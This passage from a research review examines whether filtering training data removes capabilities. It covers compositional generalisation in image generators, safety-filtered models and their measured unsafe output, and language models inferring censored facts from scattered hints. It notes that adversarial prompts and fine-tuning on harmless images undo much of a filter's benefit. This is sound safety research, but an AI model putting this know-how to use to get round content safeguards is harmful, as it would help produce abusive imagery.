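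Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) provide the most relevant evidence on this in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*. They trained small diffusion models from scratch on drawings of simple objects, then requested a value of one feature outside the trained range and checked whether accuracy on the other features fell. In a model that controlled size, position, shape and colour, an unfamiliar size did not reduce accuracy on the other three. An unfamiliar position cut accuracy on shape from 100% to 32% and on size to 79.5%, but did not affect colour. Multiplying the separate accuracies is a reasonable first estimate for many features, but it would have greatly overestimated accuracy when the position was unfamiliar.

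The product rule implies that a filter can seem to work on a small model but fail on a more capable one. Suppose a developer removes a four-part combination from the data and trains a small model that manages each part half the time. The model would draw the combination in about 6% of attempts, and the developer might conclude that the filter worked. A better model trained on the same filtered data, with 90% success on each part, would draw it about two times in three. Comparing the small model with an identical one trained on unfiltered data would reveal the mistake, because that model would probably do badly too.

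Generators have become much better at arranging familiar things. On GenEval, an automated test of whether a picture matches its prompt, the model in *Nucleus-Image* (2026) scores 0.85 out of 1 for positioning objects correctly relative to each other, compared with 0.34 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and 0.22 for FLUX.1 Dev. *EPIC* (2026) calls the benchmark substantially saturated and reports that its automatic judge has become less reliable. Sethi and colleagues raise a more basic problem with all such tests. Nobody knows which combinations were in the training data, so a high score may reflect recall.

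### How many combinations a model must see

Two studies from 2026 varied how much of the grid appeared in the training data. Sethi and colleagues used four shapes and eight colours, which makes 32 combinations. For a fixed total number of images, models did better on held-out combinations when the training images covered more combinations, with fewer images of each. With 10,000 images spread over 75% of the grid, or roughly 400 per combination, the models got both shape and colour right on every held-out combination. Adding more images of the same combinations brought no consistent gain.

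They repeated the test with other pairs of features. The table gives accuracy on one feature of each pair in held-out combinations, averaged over six training runs.

| Pair of features | Feature scored | 25% of combinations seen | 50% seen | 75% seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position and shape | Shape | 12.9% | 54.6% | 100% |
| Position and rotation | Rotation | 5.6% | 73.8% | 100% |
| Colour and count | Count | 38.2% | 37.7% | 97.4% |
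| Size and shape | Size | 26.2% | 50.5% | 72.3% |
| Shape and count | Shape | 13.3% | 13.7% | 10.0% |

All these models scored at or near 100% on the combinations they had trained on. In the last row, most of the drawings contained touching objects, which the scoring program counted as a single object, so measurement error may explain part of that failure. Results also varied a lot between runs, especially at low coverage.

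The second study, *When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?* (Jeong, Uselis and colleagues, 2026), used rendered scenes with several objects. The researchers built three ten-by-ten grids: the colour of a sphere against the colour of a cube, the colour of a sphere against its direction from another sphere, and the colour of a group of spheres against their number. They then removed up to eight diagonals of ten combinations each, or 80 of the 100 combinations, which left every colour, direction and number in the data.

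Accuracy on the unseen combinations fell in all three grids as the researchers removed more combinations from the training data, least for pairs of colours and most for directions. At the halfway point, models asked for a purple object sometimes drew a red or blue one, and models asked for seven spheres sometimes drew six or eight, so they had clearly learned something about the parts. Mistakes about direction showed no such pattern. In a more realistic version with ten kinds of everyday object, the models often drew only one of the two objects in an unseen pair.

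Jeong and colleagues describe this as a collapse of compositional generalisation and a fundamental limitation of diffusion models. "Collapse" fits their harder settings, but "fundamental limitation" seems too strong a conclusion to draw from models of about 90 million parameters trained on at most 100,000 images, particularly as accuracy on unseen combinations rose with the size of the training set. Their objection to the earlier work by Okawa and colleagues is fair. That work tested single objects whose colour and size varied continuously, which gives a model a much denser sample of combinations than real captions do.

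More images help a model that hasn't yet learned the parts, which may explain why the two studies seem to disagree about their value. Sethi and colleagues went only from 5,000 to 15,000 images of very simple drawings, and their models had already mastered the combinations they saw. Models in the other study still struggled to count even in familiar combinations.

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, found the same importance of variety in models that recognise images, and offer an explanation. With enough variety in a network's training, the list of numbers that represents a combination becomes close to the sum of a list for each part. The missing cell then follows by arithmetic:

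blue triangle = blue circle + red triangle − red circle

Uselis and colleagues prove that if the sums are exact and the parts suitably distinct, a classifier needs to see each value in only two combinations to get all the others right. Real networks have to learn this structure first, and that takes more. In one of Sethi and colleagues' tests, models that saw each shape in two colours drew about 40% of held-out combinations correctly. With four colours the figure was between 59% and 100%, depending on the grid, and with six or more it was 100%. (Another set of their models did much better after seeing each shape in about three colours, so the thresholds aren't universal.)

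This suggests that the number of different settings in which a model has seen a part matters more than the fraction of the grid it has seen. The distinction matters for large generators. Uselis and colleagues counted which nouns and adjectives occur together in LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million captioned images, and found that most pairs never did. "Melted apple" is one of their examples of a rare or missing pair. This coverage is very poor by the standard of the small grids, but a common noun like "apple" still appears with many adjectives, which may be why generators can handle so many of the missing pairs.

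### Ten billion combinations

An image generator has to combine concepts it has seen only apart, because its training data can include only a small fraction of the possible combinations. Suppose pictures vary in ten attributes, such as object, colour, material, lighting and viewpoint, and each attribute has ten possible values. Those 100 values make ten billion combinations. If every picture in LAION-400M showed a different combination, the collection would cover 4% of them. A model that could draw only combinations it had seen would therefore fail on almost every detailed prompt.

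Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, formalise this argument for simple neural networks. Memorising every combination requires a network whose size grows exponentially with the number of parts in each combination. They prove that, for a broad class of artificial tasks, the number of neurons needed to capture the rule for combining parts grows only in proportion to the number of available parts, so the advantage of learning the rule increases with the number of combinations.

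The proof shows that such a network exists, but the researchers say it is an open question when training is guaranteed to find it. In their experiments, training generally found one. Larger networks and larger sets of tasks both improved performance on held-out combinations, and the number of combinations the networks needed to see grew more slowly than the total. So a model may need to see a smaller fraction of the grid as the grid grows.

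Most of these experiments used artificial mathematical tasks. Redhardt and colleagues also tested four image generators, including SDXL and FLUX.1-dev, with prompts for images such as a panda with melons for eyes wearing a Hawaiian shirt. They trained a simple decoder to identify the requested parts from each generator's internal activity. The generators succeeded more often on the kinds of prompt where the decoder could recover the parts, as we would expect if they build pictures from separately represented components. This is only a correlation, and the researchers didn't know which combinations the generators had already seen.

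A filter that deletes one complete combination of ten values removes one cell in ten billion, and each of those values still appears in 999,999,999 others. If LAION's images were spread evenly over the grid, there would be a 96% chance that the cell was already empty and the filter had nothing to delete. Deleting every picture in which two particular values occur together removes 1% of the grid. Each value keeps 90% of its combinations, which should be plenty for learning what it looks like. Deleting one value entirely removes 10% of the grid and all the evidence about that value.

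Real collections are far from evenly spread. The counting argument shows that a useful generator must fill in a great many missing cells, but it doesn't guarantee that the generator will fill in any particular one.

### Where composition fails

A model can lose a combination when two concepts become entangled. Okawa and colleagues caused this deliberately by training on a different four corners of their cube: the large red circle, the large red triangle, the large blue circle and the small blue triangle. Every shape, colour and size was still in the data, but the only small objects were triangles, so nothing in the data separated being small from being a triangle. When asked for small circles, the model drew small triangles.

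The researchers then tried to repair the model by fine-tuning it on missing combinations. Adding large blue triangles did not teach it to control size, and adding small circles overwrote other things it had learned. The damage was therefore hard to undo with a little extra data, at least in this tiny model and when the training didn't mix in enough of the old examples. Similarly, training CLIP on sketches of cars and houses made it worse at recognising sketched dogs.

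Redhardt and colleagues describe a more general version of this problem, in which the parts in one group appear only with each other. They prove that in their artificial tasks several different rules then fit the training data equally well, so no network, however large, is guaranteed to learn the right one. Real data rarely splits so cleanly, but pandas, which are black and white in almost every photograph, come close. This would explain why Stable Diffusion recoloured the background.

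Models also struggle with values outside the trained range, even for features they control well within it. Sethi and colleagues trained models to draw circles with radii from 5 to 20 pixels. The models drew intermediate sizes such as 12.5 almost perfectly and could draw a radius of 24, but failed at 27 and above. Models that had seen between two and seven objects drew the right number in about half of attempts at zero, one, eight or nine, with large differences between training runs. Rotation was the exception, with four of ten runs handling every angle outside the range.

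Neither eight times as many images nor a much larger network reliably removed this limit. The larger network (306 million parameters, against 22 million) did better on average at counting and position, but no better at size or rotation. Here the model has to continue a scale past its end, which is a different kind of generalisation from filling in a missing combination. A developer might have more success removing everything above some level of a feature than removing isolated combinations below it.

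If a component never appeared in training, Redhardt and colleagues' networks generally failed on every task that included it. Rare components also noticeably reduced performance, but having a few very common ones did no harm.

Okawa and colleagues varied the number of images that showed a particular feature from 0 to 300. About ten images of a large blue circle were enough for the model to start learning to change colours, but it needed more images of a large red triangle before it started learning to change shapes. They conclude that a filter needn't be perfect, provided it keeps harmful material below a critical number of examples. This is more hopeful than the logarithmic pattern in the CLIP data, where the first few examples left after filtering improve performance the most. But the critical number differed between two features of the same toy world, and for one of them it was about ten.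 A developer with a real dataset would have no obvious way to find it in advance.

### Removing a combination and removing a part

These results clarify the third step in the argument that capability survives, the step from related material to what is missing. A filter that deletes a combination but leaves its parts in many other settings mostly removes examples the model doesn't need. Such a filter will tend to look effective while the model is weak and then stop working as the model improves. If a filter deletes one of the parts, the model lacks what it needs to compose the combination, and improving it at everything else doesn't supply the missing part.

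It is hard to decide what counts as a part. A user can get most of the tiger in the earlier toy example by describing a big striped cat, even though a tiger seems like a single thing. Removing tigers from the training data would therefore not stop a generator from producing the animal's general appearance. The generator still wouldn't know that the word "tiger" meant this animal, and it would probably get the pattern of the stripes wrong, since a tiger's stripes differ from a zebra's.

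A developer could in principle block a combination without deleting its parts, by also removing enough of the neighbouring combinations. In the grids built by Jeong and colleagues, models with large gaps in their training data still reliably drew pairs of coloured objects they had seen, and did worse on pairs they hadn't, which is the result a filter is meant to produce. But the researchers removed between 10 and 80 combinations to make those gaps, and anyone using the model would lose all of them, not only the harmful one. The developer would also have to leave each part in so few settings that the model doesn't learn to separate it from them, and nobody can fully inspect the training data.

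Sometimes a combination has properties that its parts don't reveal. Knowing blue and triangles is enough to predict what a blue triangle looks like, but seeing horses and donkeys separately gives a generator little basis for drawing a mule correctly. The grid experiments leave such cases out by design, and Redhardt and colleagues' definition of a compositional task excludes those in which every combination follows its own rule. Removing a dangerous subject from the training data is more likely to work the less its properties can be predicted from its parts. Safety filters on real picture collections usually target something like nudity, which is neither a single part nor a single combination.

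## Image generators trained on safety-filtered pictures

When Okawa and colleagues built their grid of shapes, companies were already filtering the training data of image generators, mostly to keep out sexual and violent pictures. The companies' accounts describe the filters and some side effects, but give almost no figures for what the filtered models could still draw. A controlled study from 2026 provides such figures, though their meaning is less clear.

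### DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion 2

In 2022, OpenAI trained classifiers to find graphic violence and sexual content among the hundreds of millions of captioned images it had collected for its generator DALL·E 2. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*, the company set the thresholds to catch nearly all such images, even if that meant losing many harmless ones, because it is easier to teach a model more later than to make it forget what it has learned. The filters removed about 5% of the data, and most of the removed images did not violate OpenAI's content policy.

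To check the filters, OpenAI trained two copies of an earlier generator, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. The filtered copy generally drew less explicit pictures, but OpenAI did not publish how much less. When asked for a chief executive, it drew almost only men, while the unfiltered copy drew men more often than women. Filtering had cut the frequency of the word "woman" in the captions by 14%, and of "man" by only 6%. OpenAI suspected that its data showed women in sexualised contexts more often, and that the classifiers might also be biased. It then gave extra weight in training to pictures that resembled the deleted ones, which brought both words back to within about 1% of their original frequency. For the next model, OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* reports that the company loosened its broad filters and added narrower ones, partly to reduce the bias against depicting women.

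Stable Diffusion 2 had a similar problem. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion 2.0 Release* describes using an existing classifier to filter adult content out of the training data. The classifier also removed many ordinary pictures of people, and users found people harder to generate. Within weeks the company had loosened the filter and fine-tuned the model on the larger dataset, as it explains in *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022). The model recovered quickly, but it had seen some people in its original training, so this didn't test whether fine-tuning can restore a subject that was wholly absent. The company's chief, Emad Mostaque, answered critics of the filter by pointing out that users could fine-tune the model with adult content themselves, according to The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes nude images and causes protests*.

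### Varying the share of unsafe pictures

Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, trained the same generator on datasets with different shares of unsafe pictures. The researchers work at DFKI, a German AI research centre, at TU Darmstadt, and at Black Forest Labs, which makes the FLUX generators. They collected 7.94 million captioned pictures, all made by other generators, and a classifier called LlavaGuard flagged 96,000 of them, or 1.2%, as unsafe. Weapons and drugs accounted for 37.5% of the flagged pictures, nudity for 27.9% and violence for 14.3%, and the other categories ranged from hate to disasters.

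Friedrich and colleagues trained a 1.2-billion-parameter generator from scratch on each of seven datasets, always for 100,000 steps of 256 pictures. They made one dataset by deleting every picture LlavaGuard had flagged as unsafe. They raised the unsafe share in others by duplicating flagged pictures or by putting all 96,000 of them into a smaller collection. Each model generated 10,000 pictures, 1,000 from ordinary prompts and 9,000 from adversarial prompts aimed at the unsafe categories. Many of the adversarial prompts came from websites where people share what they have generated, so they were not necessarily ingenious. The table gives the percentage of generated pictures that LlavaGuard flagged as unsafe.

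| Training pictures | Unsafe share | Unsafe pictures | Ordinary prompts | Adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.94 million | 0% | 0 | 1.2% | 18.3% |
| 7.94 million | 1.2% | 96,000 | 0.9% | 22.8% |
| 8.24 million | 5% | 412,000 | 1.0% | 28.2% |
| 8.64 million | 9.6% | 829,000 | 0.5% | 29.2% |
| 1 million | 1.2% | 12,100 | 0.6% | 23.8% |
| 1 million | 9.6% | 96,000 | 1.5% | 29.0% |
| 100,000 | 1.2% | 1,200 | 1.4% | 26.0% |

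With ordinary prompts, the rate stayed around 1% whatever the training data contained. There is no sign here that an unfiltered model produces explicit pictures in response to innocent requests, as OpenAI had worried it might.

With adversarial prompts, deleting the flagged pictures lowered the rate by about a fifth, from 22.8% to 18.3%. Friedrich and colleagues emphasise a larger reduction of about 10 percentage points, but that figure compares the filtered model with the model trained on data they had enriched to 5%. A developer starting from a collection like their original should expect the smaller effect.

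The French experiments left open whether the amount of leftover data or its share matters more, but here it seems to be the share. The same 96,000 unsafe pictures did more damage in a dataset of one million than in one of eight million, while a share of 1.2% gave similar results at both sizes. However, all the models trained for the same number of steps, so those with a higher share also trained on unsafe pictures more often. Each flagged picture came up about three times during training in the eight-million set and about 26 times in the one-million set.

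To test whether the share of unsafe pictures or their total number matters more, the researchers trained another model on a 0.6% share for twice as long. Its rate over all prompts was 18.8%, compared with 18.4% after the normal training length. A model trained for the normal length on a 1.2% share, and so exposed to as many unsafe pictures in total, scored 20.0%. This suggests that the share matters more, but the evidence is weak because the gap is only 1.2 points on 4,000 prompts and only one run had the longer training. If the result holds up, a larger dataset can contain more missed unsafe pictures with the same effect, which would be better for developers than a fixed critical number of examples like the one Okawa and colleagues proposed.

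Friedrich and colleagues also fitted a curve to the results. With p as the percentage of unsafe training pictures and q as the percentage of unsafe output over all prompts, it is

q = 16.6 + 10.6 × p^1.16 / (1.2^1.16 + p^1.16)

The curve rises quickly at first and levels off at about 27%. It predicts that a filter catching 90% of the unsafe pictures in the original collection, leaving a share of 0.12%, would lower the rate to 17.3%, compared with 16.6% for a filter that catches them all. The logarithmic pattern in the CLIP data implied that missed pictures would matter much more. However, the curve is based on only four different shares, with none between zero and 1.2%.

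Filtering did not clearly reduce picture quality. FID, a standard measure of how far generated pictures differ statistically from real ones, was 28.1 for the filtered model and 27.9 for the unfiltered one (lower is better). A score for how well the pictures matched their prompts was also practically the same. This is unsurprising, because the filter removed only 1.2% of the data, compared with 5% for DALL·E 2. These averages also would not reveal a change in who appears in the pictures, which was the side effect OpenAI noticed.

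The filter worked better on nudity than on violence, hate or self-harm. Pictures judged unsafe for nudity fell from 4.5% of all output to 2.7%, a reduction of 40%. The rate for violence fell only from 5.5% to 5.0%. The rates for hate and self-harm didn't fall, although there were few such pictures to count. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that a model has to see nudity to know what it looks like, whereas hate depends on the context of a scene. This resembles the difference between deleting a part and deleting a combination of parts, since a fight consists largely of people, objects and poses that also appear in harmless pictures.

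### Fine-tuning on harmless pictures

The researchers then fine-tuned every model on about 3,100 attractive photographs and other images that none of four classifiers flagged as unsafe. The filtered model's rate over all prompts rose from 16.6% to 25.3%, above the unfiltered model's 20.6% before fine-tuning. The unfiltered model's rate also rose, to 26.6%, so filtering's advantage shrank from 4.0 percentage points to 1.3.

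The paper's tentative explanation is that fine-tuning made the models more capable and their pictures more realistic, which raised the measured rates. If so, the filtered model could already compose many of these scenes but rendered them badly. A user could then undo most of the benefit of filtering by fine-tuning the model on a few thousand pictures, none of them unsafe.

The fine-tuning ran through the small collection about 1,600 times. When the researchers repeated it on another version of the model, it damaged the pictures so badly that the damage itself set off the classifier. A much shorter run on the original version produced the same 8.7-point increase, so severe damage probably doesn't explain the increase in that version.

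### Where the remaining unsafe pictures come from

A model trained without any flagged pictures still produced unsafe output 16.6% of the time. Friedrich and colleagues think this is mainly because the model combines individually safe training pictures into unsafe scenes. Their tests of several other explanations had mixed results.

One possible explanation is that the filter missed some unsafe pictures. At least two of three other classifiers flagged 1.0% of the pictures that LlavaGuard had accepted. The researchers consider this far too little to explain the remaining unsafe output, but in their experiment a share of 1.2% was enough to add four percentage points. They also trained a model after removing every picture that any of the four classifiers flagged, which removed a further 14.7% of the data. Its rate of unsafe output was 13.6%, compared with 16.6% for the ordinary filtered model.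 Missed pictures may therefore explain about three percentage points of the 16.6%, or less, because repeated tests of the ordinary filtered model gave rates from 11.4% to 20.1%. The rest could still come from pictures that all four classifiers miss, though there would probably have to be many of them.

The source of the pictures mattered at least as much as the filter. A model trained on 1.5 million real photographs that had passed LlavaGuard scored 23.1%, more than the model trained on unfiltered generated pictures. So the unsafe output that remains after filtering isn't just a result of training on generated pictures. But the researchers don't report a matching model trained on unfiltered photographs, so this result doesn't show how much filtering achieves on real data.

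Another possible source is the text encoder, a separate network that turns the prompt into numbers for the generator. Its developers had trained it on other data, to which the picture filter was not applied. Replacing it with SafeCLIP, a version of CLIP trained to unlearn unsafe associations, lowered the rate to 9.6%, compared with 14.7% for ordinary CLIP. In the first version of their paper, from May 2026, Friedrich and colleagues attributed the remaining output to the encoder. They have since found a direction in the encoder's numbers that distinguishes unsafe prompts from safe ones, but deleting it did not lower the rate (16.8%, against 15.6% before). They now point to the generator instead.

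The test doesn't justify that inference. It rules out only that the encoder carries the unsafe meaning along a single direction, and the meaning could easily be spread over many. SafeCLIP's lower rate is also ambiguous. The generator may still be able to draw the scenes but no longer receive the unsafe part of the request, in which case the ability was suppressed rather than removed.

Some of the flagged pictures are probably false alarms. All these rates come from automated classifiers, and the four classifiers flagged between 9.2% and 19.3% of the same filtered model's pictures. A quarter of the way through training, when the models still produced poor pictures, LlavaGuard flagged about a third of their output, whether or not their training data had included unsafe pictures. It apparently misclassifies some malformed pictures as unsafe. The low rate on ordinary prompts doesn't rule this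 out, because a badly drawn fight is more likely than a badly drawn landscape to look like an injury.

More direct evidence on composition is mixed. Friedrich and colleagues ran each of 256 prompts sixteen times on the filtered model. Of these prompts, 57% never produced an unsafe picture, 40% sometimes did and 2% always did. A model that composes a scene correctly only some of the time would produce this pattern, but so would inconsistent judging of the pictures. Either way, the rate for a single attempt understates how often a user who keeps trying can get an unsafe picture. A generator three times as large, trained on the filtered data, scored 16.3%, practically the same as the smaller one. This counts somewhat against composition, because one might expect a more capable model to compose more unsafe pictures, as the product rule for independent parts implies. But the larger model may not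 have been better at combining things.

Composition probably accounts for a good part of the remaining output, particularly for violence, but the study can't separate its effect from those of undetected leftovers in the training data, the encoder and false alarms. Separating these causes would require people to check the output, and a target combination that the experimenters could confirm was absent from the training data, as in the grid experiments.

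### Harm from harmless parts

Models can combine concepts they learned separately, as CameraForensics' *How ‘Safety by Design’ principles aim to change the AI industry* (2024) explains, and this already affects child-protection policy. Thorn's *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024), issued with All Tech Is Human, asks developers to remove illegal images and also to keep depictions of children and adult sexual content out of the same training set. Polgar (2024), in *All Tech Is Human Partners with Thorn and Leading Tech Companies*, lists OpenAI, Google, Meta and Stability AI among the companies in the alliance behind these principles. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (2025) reports that, in tests with a harmless stand-in, current filters offered limited protection for closed models and none for open-weight ones.

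Newer generators also produce more unsafe pictures of other kinds. Friedrich and colleagues ran their prompts through 17 open-weight models released between October 2022 and early 2026. The share of unsafe pictures rose by about 6 percentage points a year, most steeply for hate and self-harm, while nudity stayed flat. Developers may be filtering out nudity but not the rest, but the models differ in so many ways that this is a guess. Better models also follow prompts more faithfully, including unsafe ones, which may explain some of the rise.

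In *When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied this last possibility with a benchmark of 51 pairs of concepts. Each concept is harmless alone, but a picture of the two together can convey something hateful, violent or otherwise harmful. They tested 13 models with about 20,000 prompts and counted a failure only when both concepts appeared and the picture conveyed the harmful meaning. The table shows the results for four of the models.

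| Generator | Drew both concepts | Avoided the harmful picture | Avoided it when both concepts appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 48.6% | 58.5% | 14.7% |
| SDXL | 76.8% | 28.5% | 6.8% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 93.4% | 9.5% | 3.1% |
| FLUX.1 | 99.4% | 1.6% | 0.9% |

Stable Diffusion 1.4 looks much safer than FLUX.1, but mostly because it failed to draw what the prompt described. The comparison is somewhat unfair to FLUX.1, since Zhang and colleagues kept only the prompts for which that model drew the intended concepts. The other models show the same pattern with one clear exception, Janus-Pro, which is fairly recent but combines concepts poorly.

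These models may have seen some of the pairs in training, so the benchmark doesn't show that they combined the concepts unaided. It does show that a filter that judges concepts one at a time could do little, because neither concept in a pair would be removed on its own. A developer would have to recognise the harmful combinations. Zhang and colleagues trained two classifiers on half of the pairs, and both did worse on the other half. The researchers also expect the list of harmful pairs to keep changing, since the meaning of a pair depends on its social and cultural context.

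## Hidden facts inferred from scattered training examples

A developer may delete every document that states a dangerous fact and still leave many that each help narrow down what it is. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested whether a language model can combine such hints, to learn whether censoring training data works. The facts they hid were harmless, such as the name of a city.

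### Reasoning outside the prompt

In out-of-context reasoning, a model reaches a conclusion without having the relevant facts in its prompt or writing out its working. Owain Evans, who worked on the 2024 experiment, gives an example in a later primer, *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs* (2026). He asks who won the Nobel Prize in literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. A model that immediately replies "Camilo José Cela" has presumably recalled that she was born in 1989 and that Cela won that year, and combined the two facts without writing them down. Evans acknowledges that researchers often can't be sure a model hasn't memorised the answer, but he thinks this is unlikely for such an odd question.

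Both facts in that example probably appeared in the training data. In inductive out-of-context reasoning, a model can infer a fact that its training data never states. It trains on many documents that each depend on a hidden value z, but none of them gives z. It then faces questions of a different form, which it can answer reliably only if it has worked out z. This is the kind that matters for filtering, because a developer who censors a fact deletes explicit statements of z but may leave a lot of evidence for it.

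### City 50337

Treutlein and colleagues gave code names to Paris (City 50337), São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, on short questions and answers about the distance or compass direction between a code-named city and a known one. They used only known cities at least 2,000 km away, so that the model could not learn a location from a single document that named a nearby city.

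Suppose three of the documents put City 50337 about 6,500 km from Nairobi, 6,000 km from Toronto and 7,000 km from Mumbai. The first distance places it on a circle around Nairobi. The second places it on a circle around Toronto, which crosses the first circle at two points, one close to Paris and the other in the Atlantic off Western Sahara. The Atlantic point is about 9,200 km from Mumbai, so the third distance leaves only Paris, even though none of the three documents mentions Paris or France.

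The real data were less exact. The researchers shifted each distance at random by up to 200 km and then rounded it, so a single document only placed the city within a ring about 500 km wide. At 6,500 km from Nairobi, that ring covers an area roughly the size of Russia. Three rings would still overlap in an area several hundred kilometres across. But for each hidden city, the model had distances and directions to 500 known cities, with each question phrased five ways.

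After the model had trained once on these 25,225 examples, the researchers asked it in a fresh conversation which city the code name stood for. GPT-3.5 gave the right name 56% of the time, averaged over ten fine-tuned copies. It could also use what it had learned to answer a question about the city. When asked for a common food there, with four wrong options from neighbouring countries, it gave the right answer a probability of 57%, compared with 20% for blind guessing.

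A model might answer "Paris" only because Paris is famous. To account for this, Treutlein and colleagues measured, as a baseline, how often the model gave each city's name when asked about any of the code names. For multiple-choice questions, they used the model before fine-tuning as the baseline. The fine-tuned models beat both baselines.

The researchers also tried putting up to 200 of the training examples into the prompt of an ordinary GPT-3.5, which had to answer without writing out any reasoning. On the city task this worked no better than the baseline. The fine-tuned model was therefore probably not recalling a batch of distances and doing the geometry when asked. It had learned the location during training. (The comparison says little about what a model could infer from the same examples if allowed to work through them, which the researchers left for later.)

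However, it helped the models when the hidden city was famous. When it was Ankara, fine-tuned models identified it as Istanbul, even after the researchers added distances to nearby Turkish cities. The researchers therefore chose very well-known places. The models could tell Paris from London but had trouble telling Paris from a small city in France. They seem to have found roughly the right region and then named its best-known city. A model could not rely on this tendency to infer a censored fact, because it would not be inclined to give an answer that its training data never contained.

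### Coins, functions and parities

The other four tasks hide different kinds of information.

| Task | What the model trained on | What it had to infer | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | 6,000 examples, each with one flip of one of four coins | How biased each coin is | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 | Better than the baseline on the direction of the bias, weak on its size |
| Functions | 96,000 examples, mostly giving an input and output of a function with a random name | The rule behind each of 19 functions | GPT-3.5 | Correct definitions for most of the simple functions |
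| Mixture of functions | 6,000 examples produced by two unnamed functions | Which two of five functions they were | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 | Poor, but better than the baseline |
| Parity | 32,000 examples saying whether a sum of hidden zeros and ones was even or odd | The value of each of eight variables | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3 | GPT-3.5 gave the correct values 80% probability on average |

The coin task shows how many documents a model can pool. Some models were trained on flips of a coin that came up heads 70% of the time, others on flips of an 80% coin. Treutlein and colleagues calculated that even an ideal observer needs 122 flips to tell the two coins apart nine times in ten. In that many flips, the coins give about 85 and 98 heads, but chance typically shifts the count by four or five. When asked directly, every model preferred 80%, but those trained on the 80% coin preferred it more strongly.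 The researchers could use the strength of this preference to correctly sort 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models by coin. The models therefore contained the information, although a user who asked once would often have got a wrong answer.

Results on functions were erratic. GPT-3.5 could define x − 1 about 65% of the time but showed no sign of inferring x + 5, for which it often answered x + 1, x + 2 or x + 3. The researchers offer several guesses about why but don't choose between them. The model also struggled with functions that multiply by one number and then add another. But it did well on x + 883 in a separate test, and it could find an input that would produce a given output.

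The mixture task removes the code name, where the model might otherwise have stored the answer. GPT-3.5 learned to predict the outputs almost perfectly but did badly at identifying the two functions that produced them, so a model can evidently learn a pattern without being able to describe it.

The parity task is slightly easier than it looks. The program that wrote the sums could use a variable more than once, and in A + B + A + B + C the repeated variables cancel, which leaves the value of C. If four-, five- and six-term sums were equally common, about 6% of the documents revealed a variable's value like this. To work out a variable from the other documents, the model has to combine several sums.

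GPT-4 did better overall than GPT-3.5 on the four tasks that both were tested on. On three of these it was no better at the training task, so the gain came from drawing conclusions rather than from fitting the examples. This suggests that the ability grows with scale, but the comparison covers only two models, and their architecture and fine-tuning method may differ. Results from Llama 3, whose sizes are known, give less support. On the parity task, the 8-billion-parameter model was better than the 70-billion-parameter model at stating the hidden values, while the larger model was better at using them in some other tasks.

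### From prepared examples to web text

Treutlein and colleagues concluded in 2024 that models at the time were unlikely to infer hidden facts from scattered training examples in situations that matter for safety, which would require much more complex inferences. Results varied between runs and depended on how the question was worded. The study tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now old, so its success rates are a poor guide to what newer models can do. The design also made the task easier, and this would still be true with a better model.

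Nearly every training document in the experiments contained a hint, whereas a web-scale collection might hold a few hundred hints about a dangerous fact among billions of unrelated pages, along with errors and contradictions. In the city task, the model also had a standing instruction saying that each code stood for a real city and that it had access to the real names. The instruction identified the kind of answer to look for, but scattered evidence about a laboratory procedure has no such label.

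The model was also fine-tuned on the hints after it had already learned geography. In pretraining, a model would see the hints while still learning everything else, possibly before the relevant background. This could make inference harder, though the researchers point out that the greater variety of pretraining data could also help.

The experiment doesn't show how few hints are enough, which is what a developer would most like to know. Three distances are enough in principle to locate a city, but Treutlein and colleagues trained the models on 5,045 examples for each city and did not try to reduce the number.

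### Reasoning or ordinary concept learning

One objection is that the experiment shows only ordinary concept learning, which shouldn't be called reasoning. GPT-3.5 could already discuss Paris, or the function x + 14, before fine-tuning. Each training step slightly strengthened the link between the code name and whichever existing concept best predicted the answers. Once that link was strong enough, the model could say about City 50337 whatever it could already say about Paris.

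In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight model, often amounted to adding one fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's internal activity. On the city and function tasks, they also trained such a vector directly and added it only where the code name appeared. The model then answered the test questions at least as well as it did after fine-tuning. They suggest that the vector pushes the model towards a concept it already has.

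They call this a "fuzzy hypothesis", and one of their results fits it badly. If the vector simply turned the code name into "London", it should resemble the difference between the model's activity on "London" and on the code name. It usually didn't, and repeated training runs produced quite different vectors.

A model also doesn't always make the link when its training data would allow it. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned all of Gemma's layers, the model almost completely failed the city and function tests. When they trained only a single well-chosen layer, it achieved high accuracy on a function and some success on a city, probably because this kept it from fitting the training examples too closely. A developer who tried only the first method would have concluded that Gemma couldn't infer the hidden facts.

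A developer who had censored the identity of City 50337 would have failed whether or not this counts as reasoning. But the explanation matters for filtering out a whole subject, because linking a new label to a familiar concept is easier than acquiring a concept that the data lack. The city task resembles deleting the sentence "City 50337 is Paris" and keeping everything else about Paris. Filtering out a whole subject is more like deleting every mention of Paris, including its name, its country and its food. The distances would still imply a location, and the model might learn to predict further distances from it, but it could not name the city or say anything else about it.

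Some facts lie between these extremes because a model can build them from familiar parts, as image generators do with colours and shapes. The function x + 883 was probably rare in GPT-3.5's training data, but the model was already familiar with addition and the number 883. A model might recover a missing quantity in an otherwise familiar procedure in the same way, if enough of the remaining text depends on that quantity.

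A model might also use concepts it has inferred to infer others, which would be more worrying. In the closest test in the 2024 experiment, GPT-3.5 had to apply one inferred function to the output of another. It beat the baseline by only 6 percentage points, even though it had practised such combinations with other functions. It did better when adding or subtracting the outputs of two functions, beating the baseline by 20 points.

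### Later results

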